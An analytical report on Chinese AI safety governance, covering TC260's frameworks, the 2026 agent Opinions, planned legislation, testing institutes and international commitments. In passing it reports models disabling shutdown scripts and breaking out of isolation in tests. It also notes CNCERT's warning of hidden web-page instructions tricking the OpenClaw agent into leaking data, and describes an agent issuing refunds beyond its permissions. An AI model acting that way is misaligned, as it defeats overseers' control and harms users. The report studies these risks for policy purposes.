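The framework's advice to companies has grown with each edition. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes the second edition as a move from a static list of risks to managing a system's full life cycle. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies should now build safety into every step from design to withdrawal. An official at a research institute that helped write the framework describes three layers of checking, in which the company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators review and spot-check.

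The capacity for such checks is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, told the broadcaster that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. None of his examples tests whether a model can help make a weapon or escape human control, which shows that these risks are not the immediate focus.

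### From guidance to standards

No edition of the framework is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, confirmed this for the third edition in an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described that edition as setting out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Wen also called it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they manage the risks of AI products. Companies therefore have some reason to follow it before they have to.

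The CAC appears to have chosen this route deliberately. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator has not hurried to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates.

Whether the framework leads to rules depends partly on its audience. Each edition has an English translation, and the first had an explicit diplomatic purpose, but Sheehan and Singer conclude that the second was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. Their best evidence is that TC260 released it at Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly met the following week. The third edition's timing is little evidence of a diplomatic motive. It came out nine days before Xi's visit to the United States, but at the same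 annual event as the year before.

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, and they have some evidence for the speed. In January 2025, four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Within nine months the authorities had put several of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, into effect.

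Labelling is weak evidence for severe risks, though. Chinese rules on synthetic media already required labels before the first framework existed, so the framework at most helped along something the CAC wanted anyway. Other items have moved more slowly or in weaker forms:

- On grading, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard ten days after it released the second edition.
- On emergencies, it published a practice guide on 22 September 2025 for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks.
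- On agents, OhmyNews reports that China has issued an identity standard, GB/Z 185-2026. The prefix GB/Z marks a guidance document, which is weaker than a mandatory standard.

In May 2026, TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). But none of the framework's items on loss of control or weapons appears to have become a binding duty for developers yet.

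One reason may be that influential advisers did not consider the matter urgent. Concordia AI reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. The cases in the 2026 framework make that ranking harder to defend, since some of the behaviour involved has now occurred, though mostly in tests.

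### The proposal for frontier safety policies

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a proposal by Zhang and colleagues that first appeared in November 2025, suggests how China could fill part of this gap with tools it already has. It starts from China's system for handling emergencies such as floods and epidemics, which has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. Chinese authorities have begun to extend this system to AI, but the first two phases still lack concrete mechanisms for it.

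The researchers want developers to fill it with frontier safety policies, which several Western AI companies already publish. In these policies, a developer decides in advance which dangerous abilities to test for, what result would count as a warning, and how it will respond. Suppose a company tests a new model before release and finds that it gives beginners substantial help in growing a dangerous virus. The test provides the warning that emergency planning calls for. For prevention, the policy might require stronger safeguards against misuse and better protection of the weights, and forbid release until both are in place.

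The proposal's definition of a catastrophe is meant to fit existing law. It includes events that cause at least billions of dollars of damage, in line with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan and with California's SB 53. The proposal considers two ways this could happen: malicious users could use AI to build weapons of mass destruction, or an AI could evade its developers' control, gather resources and copy itself. It notes that TC260's framework acknowledges both risks and calls for common guidelines on catastrophic risks. The 2026 edition, published a year later, still promises to study them.

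Linking frontier safety to emergency planning is politically clever because Chinese officials already know and accept that system. But officials can assign a flood to a tier after measuring its damage, whereas a developer must decide before release whether a test score means that a model could cause damage on that scale, and nobody has a reliable way to do this. If companies also set their own thresholds, a company in a hurry can set them high. The proposal would therefore need outside review, or the mandatory evaluations that the same researchers recommend, to restrain the least careful developers.

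### The 2026 Opinions on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued China's first policy document devoted to AI agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates it and sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way." Much of the policy document promotes agents in industries from energy to education.

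The main safety idea is to divide decisions into three tiers:

1. Decisions that only the user may make.
2. Decisions that the agent may make once the user has authorised them.
3. Decisions that the agent may make on its own.

The user should always know what the agent does and keep the final say, including over decisions in the third tier. The Opinions do not assign particular actions to a tier. Geopolitechs lists some that companies will have to classify, such as paying a bill, deleting files, emailing a customer or approving a loan.

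Mondaq's legal commentary *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* (2026) uses an example to show why the tiers matter. A company sets up a customer-service agent to check order statuses but gives it wider permissions than it needs, and the agent starts issuing refunds. Under the Opinions, the company should have decided beforehand whether refunds need authorisation, and the agent should not have exceeded its authorisation.

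The user's right to the final say offers less protection when an agent's action is hard to undo. A user can cancel an order that an agent placed by mistake, but that right helps little after the agent has deleted the only copy of a file. The Opinions would be stronger if they explicitly placed hard-to-undo actions in the first two tiers, where they belong.

### Do the Opinions bind companies?

Reports differ on how binding the Opinions are. The Straits Times writes that they "require" developers to get better at noticing and stopping agents that misbehave, and at recovering afterwards. In the Geopolitechs translation, this passage comes under the heading of improving the tools for building agents, and it calls for developing security tools that strengthen these abilities. That is a research goal, and it doesn't specify what a company must install or by when. Elsewhere the Opinions call for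 guardrails on agents' behaviour and for people to help review and block their actions, but they set no testable requirement there either.

The Opinions do not bind companies under this report's definition of a binding requirement. Their safety provisions create no penalties of their own, and where they mention filing, testing, recalls or disciplinary action, they refer to existing laws and standards. Their form also suggests that they are not binding, since opinions mainly guide officials, and the commentary on Mondaq calls the text a policy document.

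Some commentary nevertheless describes the Opinions as enforceable from 15 July 2026. That date probably comes from the rules on services that imitate human companions, which took effect that day. The two are easy to mix up because the Opinions also warn against agents that make children and old people emotionally dependent.

Companies still have legal reasons to follow the Opinions. If the refund agent leaks personal data or loses customers' money, the company can be liable under data protection, consumer or contract law. A court or regulator might then ask whether the company had set sensible limits on what the agent could do. According to the Mondaq commentary, companies that cannot show who authorised an action are likely to have trouble defending themselves.

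The Opinions also tell the CAC and the responsible ministries to decide which uses to allow in sensitive sectors, and to apply filing, testing and recalls there. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting and platform rules. They support mandatory standards in health care, transport, the media and public security.

This division depends on where people use an agent, so it could miss severe risks in the same way as the filing rules do. Office work is in the lighter category, yet an office assistant that writes software may be very good at breaking into computers. The setting is a good guide to the harm from ordinary mistakes, since a wrong answer matters more in a hospital than in a video game, but it is a poor guide to what an agent could do if someone misused it or if it strayed from its assigned task.

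Geopolitechs reports a disagreement among experts that may explain the choice. Many Chinese experts think American scenarios of out-of-control agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and switch it off. Such limits do make a takeover harder, and this is a reasonable reply to the more fanciful scenarios, but it assumes that the limits hold. TC260's examples from four months later include models that disabled their shutdown scripts and broke out of isolation, so the experts now need evidence that Chinese companies' controls are better than the ones that failed.

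### The general AI law

China's plans for a general AI law have become vaguer since 2023. In its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, the State Council listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to submit to the NPC Standing Committee, the less urgent of its categories and one with no deadline. The 2025 plan dropped the bill and referred only to legislative work for the healthy development of AI.

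AI legislation continued after the removal. Concordia AI read the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law as part of a broader strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate one. This is quicker and lets ministries keep their areas of authority. It also makes rules specifically for frontier models less likely, because no existing law is about them.

Scholars have also drafted AI laws, and two of these drafts show what a Chinese frontier rule could look like. In 2023, a team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that would have required developers to get a permit for AI on a "negative list" of risky systems and only to register other systems. In March 2024, a group that included scholars from the China University of Political Science and Law proposed heavier duties for "critical AI", which included foundation models above a certain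 level of computing power, parameters or use.

The second draft in particular resembles the European approach, since it identifies powerful models partly by size and attaches safety duties to them. Chinese lawyers had evidently thought of this approach, but neither draft has official backing or legal standing. In 2025 Geopolitechs judged that academic debates of this kind had limited influence on policy. But the debate has continued, and Concordia AI reported on expert drafts of an AI law again in October 2026.

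The planning documents leave the form of legislation open. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, call for better laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines on AI. Guo, the foreign ministry spokesman, used almost the same list in September 2026, according to ETV Bharat. The government could meet these goals through amendments and ministry rules, without passing a general AI law.

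Officials have sounded more urgent since the summer of 2026. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, as The Straits Times reports. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC announced faster legislation itself, and Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese report, gives the most detail on what he has in mind:

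- Laws would support the basic elements of AI, namely data, computing power and algorithms, and regulate its most important uses.
- Safety standards and ethical guidelines would apply from a model's development to its operation.
- Companies would get transition periods, and each industry could have "sandboxes" in which to try things out and correct mistakes under supervision.
- Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.
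- The government would regularly review the rules and change those that no longer fit.

The disclosure duty is the most interesting of these because, like the incident reporting in European and Californian law, it would give regulators information they cannot get by testing chatbots for banned content. Standards that apply from the development stage could also cover models that companies have not yet offered to the public, which the Interim Measures do not cover.

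Wang did not give a threshold for frontier models, a list of tests or any penalties, and the planned "standards" could be mandatory or recommended. It is therefore premature for Báo Mới to describe them as among the fullest guidance yet on preventing loss of control. Wang also said China would keep encouraging open AI development under the Five-Year Plan, so any rule restricting open-weight releases would conflict with that stated policy. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published a draft general AI law.

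### A mandatory standard for humanoid robots

The authorities can quickly opt for binding rules when a product worries them. In December 2026, MIIT announced that it would seek public comment on a plan for a mandatory national ethics standard for humanoid robots (Global Times, 2026). The ministry is still consulting on whether to develop the standard, so manufacturers have no new duties yet.

The planned standard would require a robot to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is on, and its user to confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand. Users could turn off the emotional mode with one touch. The standard would also limit emotional companionship and bar robots from encouraging dependence. Each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier, and all its data would have to be erased before it is scrapped.

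A mandatory standard is attractive here for several reasons. Robots are physical goods, which Chinese authorities have long regulated this way, and an inspector can easily check whether a switch works. The industry is also growing fast. China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and officials expect over 100,000 for the year. The subject is also familiar, since the rules on companion chatbots already deal with emotional dependence.

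The difference may be partly because it is much harder to write a test for whether a model could help with a biological weapon. But that does not explain all of it, because inspectors could check some other safety requirements almost as easily as a robot's emotional mode. For example, a mandatory standard could require that an agent stop when its user tells it to, keep a record of its actions and have no way to change its own shutdown script. TC260 has already recommended some of these measures as guidance.

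China's rules on robot exports are further along than its rules on robot ethics. In the same week, the commerce ministry and the customs authority announced that exporters will need licences from 29 December for certain legged robots and for specified joints, software and technology. The ministry says the licences are needed because armies could use the robots for reconnaissance or bomb disposal.

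## China's AI safety institutions and what they are able to do

TC260's 2026 framework calls for outside checks on AI systems. Several Chinese institutes can test a model for severe risks, but none can stop a company from releasing it. The CAC can block the launch of a public service, but its main test standard does not cover severe risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, does not test or regulate models.

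### How CnAISDA came about

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, gives the fullest account of the network. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. It traces CnAISDA back to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study advanced models and test them for dangerous abilities. Some of China's leading AI experts wanted China to have one too. During 2024, rival groups set up institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

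China had no official AI safety institute in November 2024, when the United States convened a new international network of such institutes in San Francisco, and it was not among the ten initial members. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), the lack of an institute seems to have been at least part of the reason China was left out of important technical discussions. CnAISDA debuted three months later, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit.

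Eight institutions founded CnAISDA: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two bodies under MIIT (CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development). Tsinghua is the hub, and CnAISDA's address and phone number are there.

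The people behind CnAISDA take severe AI risks seriously. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua and China's only winner of the Turing Award, said at the 2024 WAIC that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated." Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced CnAISDA internationally, although its website does not list her.

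Singer and colleagues think the government preferred a coalition to a new agency because a coalition let it avoid choosing among the rivals and keep its regulatory options open. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes from existing organisations. Singer and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the result, since officials have not published their reasons. It is also possible that none of the rivals was strong enough to win.

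The industry-development centre is an unusual member because it had done little work on AI. It may be there to handle administration, as it does for industry associations, or to represent the interests of development. The network's name also balances safety and development, with "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese.

As of June 2025, CnAISDA did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English at that time, which suggests that it was not meant to supervise Chinese developers.

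Its launch document is nevertheless ambitious. It proposes early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, and calls for the international community to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. But it addresses these proposals to governments and institutes around the world and sets no specific tasks for Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues conclude that the experts' concern is genuine, while the government's support probably comes mostly from a wish to take part in global discussions.

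### What CnAISDA has done since mid-2025

Since then, CnAISDA's activity has been mainly meetings. At the July 2025 WAIC it hosted panels with foreign experts, and Chinese companies renewed their December 2024 safety commitments under its name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek signed the original commitments but not the renewed ones. These details come from AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 follow-up by the Carnegie researchers. By then an NDRC official had publicly confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA, but the network still had no dedicated staff or budget.

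A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening dialogue at WAIC on evaluating frontier models and on safety standards, as Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance reported in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing and named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks. Speakers from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory presented their own institutions' research. CnAISDA can evidently bring the right people together, but its members still do the technical work.

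CnAISDA's role is limited even abroad, where it deals with other institutes and experts while the foreign ministry handles talks between governments. Sun Xiaobo of the ministry led the Chinese delegation when China and Britain held their first government dialogue on AI in May 2025, according to issue 21 of AI Safety in China.

In September 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that the planned world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety governance. That organisation, WAICO, now exists, but CnAISDA held its evening dialogue two days after WAICO's signing ceremony and still described itself as representing China. WAICO also reaches different countries from CnAISDA. According to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*, no major Western democracy joined WAICO, so it cannot easily be China's link to the safety institutes in London or Washington.

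The predicted replacement has therefore not happened so far. Geopolitechs was more accurate about priorities, since Xi celebrated WAICO's founding at the conference's opening ceremony, while CnAISDA got an evening session. WAICO is also new, and could still take over more of this work.

### The "AI safety supervision system"

In July 2024, seven months before CnAISDA's launch, the Party's plenary set a more demanding goal, an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", but its decision did not define the risks. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province also called in *People's Daily* for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

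The Carnegie researchers wrote in AI Frontiers that China got something closer to an engagement platform than a supervision system. Many observers had expected an institute that would test frontier models. The leadership had not dropped the idea of supervision, however. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

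A system that could deal with severe risks would need to get hold of models before release, employ people who can test them for dangerous abilities, and be able to delay a release when the results are bad. Different Chinese bodies now hold parts of this:

| What supervision needs | Who has it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models before release | The CAC, for public services that must file; test institutes, if the developer agrees | Models that a company uses only internally |
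| Technical staff | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Beijing-AISI | A right to demand a model |
| Authority to delay a release | The CAC, for public services that must file | Clear authority over internal use and ordinary open-weight releases |

The CAC comes closest to being a supervisor. According to Asia Society, it works with technical bodies such as CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, on its filing procedure. The Party commission above it includes Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, so a warning about a dangerous model could reach the leadership quickly.

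Suppose an institute finds that an unreleased model gives beginners real help in making a pathogen more contagious. If the developer is about to launch the model as a public chatbot, the institute could alert the CAC, which could hold up the filing. If the developer plans only to publish the weights, or to use the model for its own research, no Chinese rule clearly specifies whom the institute should alert or gives that body the power to act. The commerce ministry would gain some control over open releases under the draft export list, but it has promised to approve them automatically.

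Concordia AI reported in late 2025 that a senior legal scholar wanted the central government to have authority to pause the development or use of AI systems that pose existential risks. This suggests that the government does not clearly have that authority already. In practice the Party could probably stop a project, but developers and testers would have no agreed threshold or procedure to go by.

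### The institutes that test models

CAICT has the most developed official testing programme. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024 and released version 2.0 on 10 February 2026. The new version adds a "frontier safety" category that covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as issue 26 of AI Safety in China describes. It also adds tests for agents and for sectors such as energy and finance.

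CAICT's published results have lagged behind its plans. Its 2025 results covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, although the original benchmark was meant to cover more. Its first 2026 results were for agents that run on a user's device. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The test categories announced for the first half of 2026 again covered only part of the new benchmark.

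CAICT cannot require developers to take part in its safety tests. It invites companies to register, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, and it has usually published the results without naming the models. A company with a worrying model can stay away, and if it takes part and fails, its customers may never find out.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has tested Chinese and foreign models for severe risks and published a risk framework with Concordia AI. It can't compel developers to do anything, but it can test open-weight models without anyone's permission because the weights are public. This is an advantage in China, though these tests happen too late to prevent a model's release.

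The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), directed by Zeng Yi, does similar work for the capital. Singer and colleagues describe it as a kind of safety institute for the Beijing municipality that appears to evaluate Chinese models. It is not one of CnAISDA's founding institutions, although Zeng appears on the network's website. DigiChina dates its launch to September 2024, but Asia Society dates it to February 2025. None of these accounts describes it as having any power over developers.

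In July 2026, MIIT started a further testing project through a different institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Under human supervision, testers will feed models large numbers of automatically varied inputs and look for false answers, data leaks and ways round the safeguards.

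The notice specifies 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654, the standard behind the CAC's filing procedure, also has 31 risks in five categories, so the new benchmark will probably test for much the same things. That would help companies prepare a filing but would add little on weapons or loss of control. Participation in the benchmark was also voluntary. MIIT could make it binding later by writing it into a mandatory standard, but the notice, as Chen reports it, does not do so.

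### The standards working group

TC260 may have more influence on developers than any of the test institutes, because the CAC checks filings against TC260's standards. On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced WG9, a working group devoted to AI safety. Before that, a group on emerging technologies handled most of this work, alongside subjects such as quantum computing.

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. His deputies come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security (the national police), and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Unlike CnAISDA's list of founders, WG9 includes both technical experts and people from the security agencies. At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results.

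Four days later, TC260 published more practical priorities for 2026. They include grading AI applications, agent safety, safeguards, data protection and services that imitate people, but there is no separate item on weapons or loss of control. This fits TC260's record. Its first national standards on AI security, finished in 2025, dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China.

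Loss of control is most likely to enter the standards through work on agent safety. Soon after WG9 was created, TC260 published a 90-page report on agents, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises. Most of the 11 threats in the report are practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. But the report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help against an agent that escapes its operators' control.

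More than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations attended WG9's May 2026 meeting, according to Trivium China. With so many participants, a standard can spread quickly once agreed, but the developers among them also have a chance to weaken it. WG9 cannot compel anyone to follow its standards, which would bind developers only if the CAC adopted them for filings.

### How the bodies reacted to OpenClaw

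The spread of OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in China in early 2026, shows how these bodies share out a new problem. AI Safety in China describes the sequence:

- On 5 February MIIT's vulnerability database warned of security risks in some versions.
- In mid-March CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data.
- A week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using it safely, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual".
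- TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, using and removing it.
- The AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that MIIT guides, tested the cloud services that host it.
- Beijing-AISI released a security audit tool.

The authorities noticed the problem early and reached many people. A social media topic about the lobster manual got more than a million views. But the steps on this list are warnings, advice and voluntary tests from half a dozen bodies with no evident leader. Such measures may be enough for software with security holes, because users can patch or remove it. A model that could help someone build a weapon would need a quick decision before release, since guidance issued afterwards would be of little use.

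### Expertise and authority in Beijing and Washington

Asia Society uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for the split between bodies that can test models and bodies that can stop them. This split takes a different form in the United States.

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, but the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot license a model or stop its release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations for the time being.

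A US executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of frontier models' cyber abilities. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but they can decline. In at least one case, the US government has imposed a binding restriction, using export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

China's regulator can keep a public AI service off the market, but it tests mainly for banned content and ordinary harms. Testers in the United States look for dangerous abilities and work closely with the leading developers, but they depend on the developers' voluntary cooperation. China would mainly need to add tests for dangerous abilities to an existing procedure, which looks easier on paper than creating a new power to block releases, as the United States would need to do.

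The tests would still need people and secure facilities. Asia Society finds no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with the country's leading AI companies as CAISI's testers do with American ones. The Chinese institutes also do not appear to have the links with cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies that they would need for classified tests. To test whether a model can help with a nuclear weapon, for example, an institute needs to work with people who know which information is secret. The US energy department's nuclear security agency has run classified tests on Anthropic's models since 2024.

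Asia Society thinks talks with the United States could push China to concentrate testing in a few CnAISDA members and give them more authority. This would give American officials a clear counterpart and be the strongest sign yet that China was building the supervision system of 2024. Participants in CnAISDA's 2026 dialogue discussed the role of safety institutes, but the Tsinghua account mentions no new powers for any of them.

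### What happens in private

These case studies rely on interviews, official documents, websites and event reports, which are good evidence of an organisation's members, budget and formal powers but not of private contacts between AI companies and officials. Those contacts may matter more than formal powers in China, because a company that depends on official goodwill may treat a request as an order.

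Some of the channels between officials and industry are visible from outside. SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* reports that an MIIT deputy director-general, a former MIIT vice minister and CAICT's president met industry leaders at the alliance's plenary meeting in February 2026. The guest list does not show whether anyone discussed delaying a model. Outsiders would probably not hear about it if the CAC asked a developer about biological weapons while reviewing a filing.

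The experts' influence is just as hard to trace. Yao, for example, works through CnAISDA, his university and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings. At the London meeting in April 2026, he and others signed a warning about AI-driven cyber attacks and biological misuse (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). If Chinese leaders later adopt a similar position, it will be hard to tell which channel influenced them, or whether they reached it independently.

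Private pressure from officials could therefore make Chinese oversight stricter than the documents suggest, but it is a weak substitute for a rule. Officials can ask a developer to wait only if they know that a model is dangerous, and they depend on the developer to tell them if the model is unreleased.

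## The record in international forums

China's international commitments are easier to track than private pressure at home because governments publish what they sign. Since 2023, China has written or endorsed a series of texts on AI governance, most of them political statements that no authority can enforce. The agreement founding WAICO is a treaty that China has ratified, but published accounts of it describe training and cooperation rather than safety duties.

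### The Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. It sets out China's own position, so no other country had to sign it. China called for AI to stay under human control and for governments to test systems and grade them by risk. It also claimed an equal right for every country to develop AI. It objected to exclusive blocs and to the use of technological advantages to hold others back, a complaint that applies to American export controls.

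Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, attended the Bletchley Park summit. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed its declaration, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), and the British government's list of signatories includes China. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether accidental or deliberate. They promised to study these risks together and base policies on them, but each government could choose its own approach.

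Both texts had some effect in China, but neither led to a binding requirement on severe risks. The most direct documented link is between the Initiative and TC260's first safety framework. The Bletchley summit prompted the efforts behind CnAISDA.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

China attended the ministers' session at the Seoul summit in May 2024 but is not listed among the 27 countries that signed the ministerial statement with the European Union. The signatories planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They mentioned models that could evade human oversight or help people make chemical or biological weapons.

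This statement came closer than the other summit statements to the contents of a binding frontier rule, so China's absence from it is significant. But it does not prove that Chinese officials opposed thresholds in principle. Four months later, TC260 recommended a threshold for registering AI systems. Beijing may have objected to the forum, to other parts of the text, or to working out thresholds with a mostly Western group.

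One Chinese developer, Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed a separate set of company commitments in Seoul. The pledge 17 Chinese companies signed that December partly overlaps with them, and the World Internet Conference lists the two together as examples of industry commitments.

China signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, while the United States and Britain did not. CnAISDA made its debut at that summit. China also joined more than 80 countries, including the United States, in endorsing the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026. Both texts are voluntary and focus on widening access to AI and its benefits, with much less about severe risks than the Bletchley declaration. China's signature in Paris strongly suggests that it wants to take part in these meetings, but gives little reason to think it accepts limits on frontier models.

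### The United Nations

China led General Assembly resolution 78/311 on AI capacity building, which was adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024. The resolution encourages countries to help developing states acquire skills, infrastructure and access to AI. It is not binding and places no requirements on Chinese developers, so the lack of a domestic rule does not show that China ignored it. Training for foreign officials and engineers is a better test of whether China has acted on it. In July 2026 Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*).

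In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two more bodies, both with China's support. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence on the risks and benefits of AI without prescribing policy, and it released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which can't impose rules on member states, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. This was the first UN meeting on AI governance for all member states.

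The UN received more than 1,500 submissions for the Geneva meeting. According to Graylin and colleagues, most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized capacity building. China's emphasis on capacity building is therefore fairly normal for a government, and it would be unfair to call it a peculiarly Chinese way of avoiding safety.

### The Action Plan and the Shanghai conference

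China's most detailed safety proposals abroad are in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which came out at WAIC in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) counts 13 proposals. Several would require real work from governments:

- shared platforms for safety tests whose results countries would mutually recognise
- a global framework for exchanging information about threats
- systems for tracing misuse
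- safety guidelines and a compliance system for open-source communities
- risk assessments, with measures to reduce the risks and respond to emergencies

Mutual recognition would be the hardest of these for China. Another country could rely on a Chinese test for biological misuse only if the tester had a known method and access to the model, and China's test institutes cannot demand that access.

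The plan is not binding, and it was issued in the conference's name rather than the central government's. Concordia AI could not identify a government body responsible for it or a way to put it into effect. A ministerial meeting at the conference, with more than 30 countries and international organisations, also produced no immediate results. Science Minister Yin Hejun told the meeting that technological monopolies and unequal access to AI were major challenges.

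A year later, WAIC's chair issued a statement calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, along with international mechanisms for managing crises. Such statements express the host's view and need no signatures. The Politburo had asked for much the same domestic systems in April 2025, so Chinese diplomats were at least partly repeating the leadership's domestic requests to an international audience.

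### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated goals were to cooperate on innovation, narrow the gap in access to AI and coordinate governance. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help design it. Concordia AI found few details and no timetable at that point.

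WAICO's founding agreement followed within a year. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed it for China on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending. The organization is headquartered in Shanghai and invokes the principles of the UN Charter. Graylin and colleagues report that its 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela.

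WAICO's purposes include making AI development beneficial, safe and fair, according to the World Internet Conference. The activities announced around its launch were more specific and had little to do with severe risks. Xi offered training places and promised cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Graylin and colleagues describe WAICO as an infrastructure and training initiative for developing countries.

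Neither account mentions a duty on members to test frontier models, report incidents or hold back a dangerous release. Neither describes a WAICO body that could inspect developers or settle safety disputes. A general purpose such as "safe" development would give a Chinese regulator little to enforce. There is no sign that the agreement commits China to a frontier safety rule as well as to the organisation.

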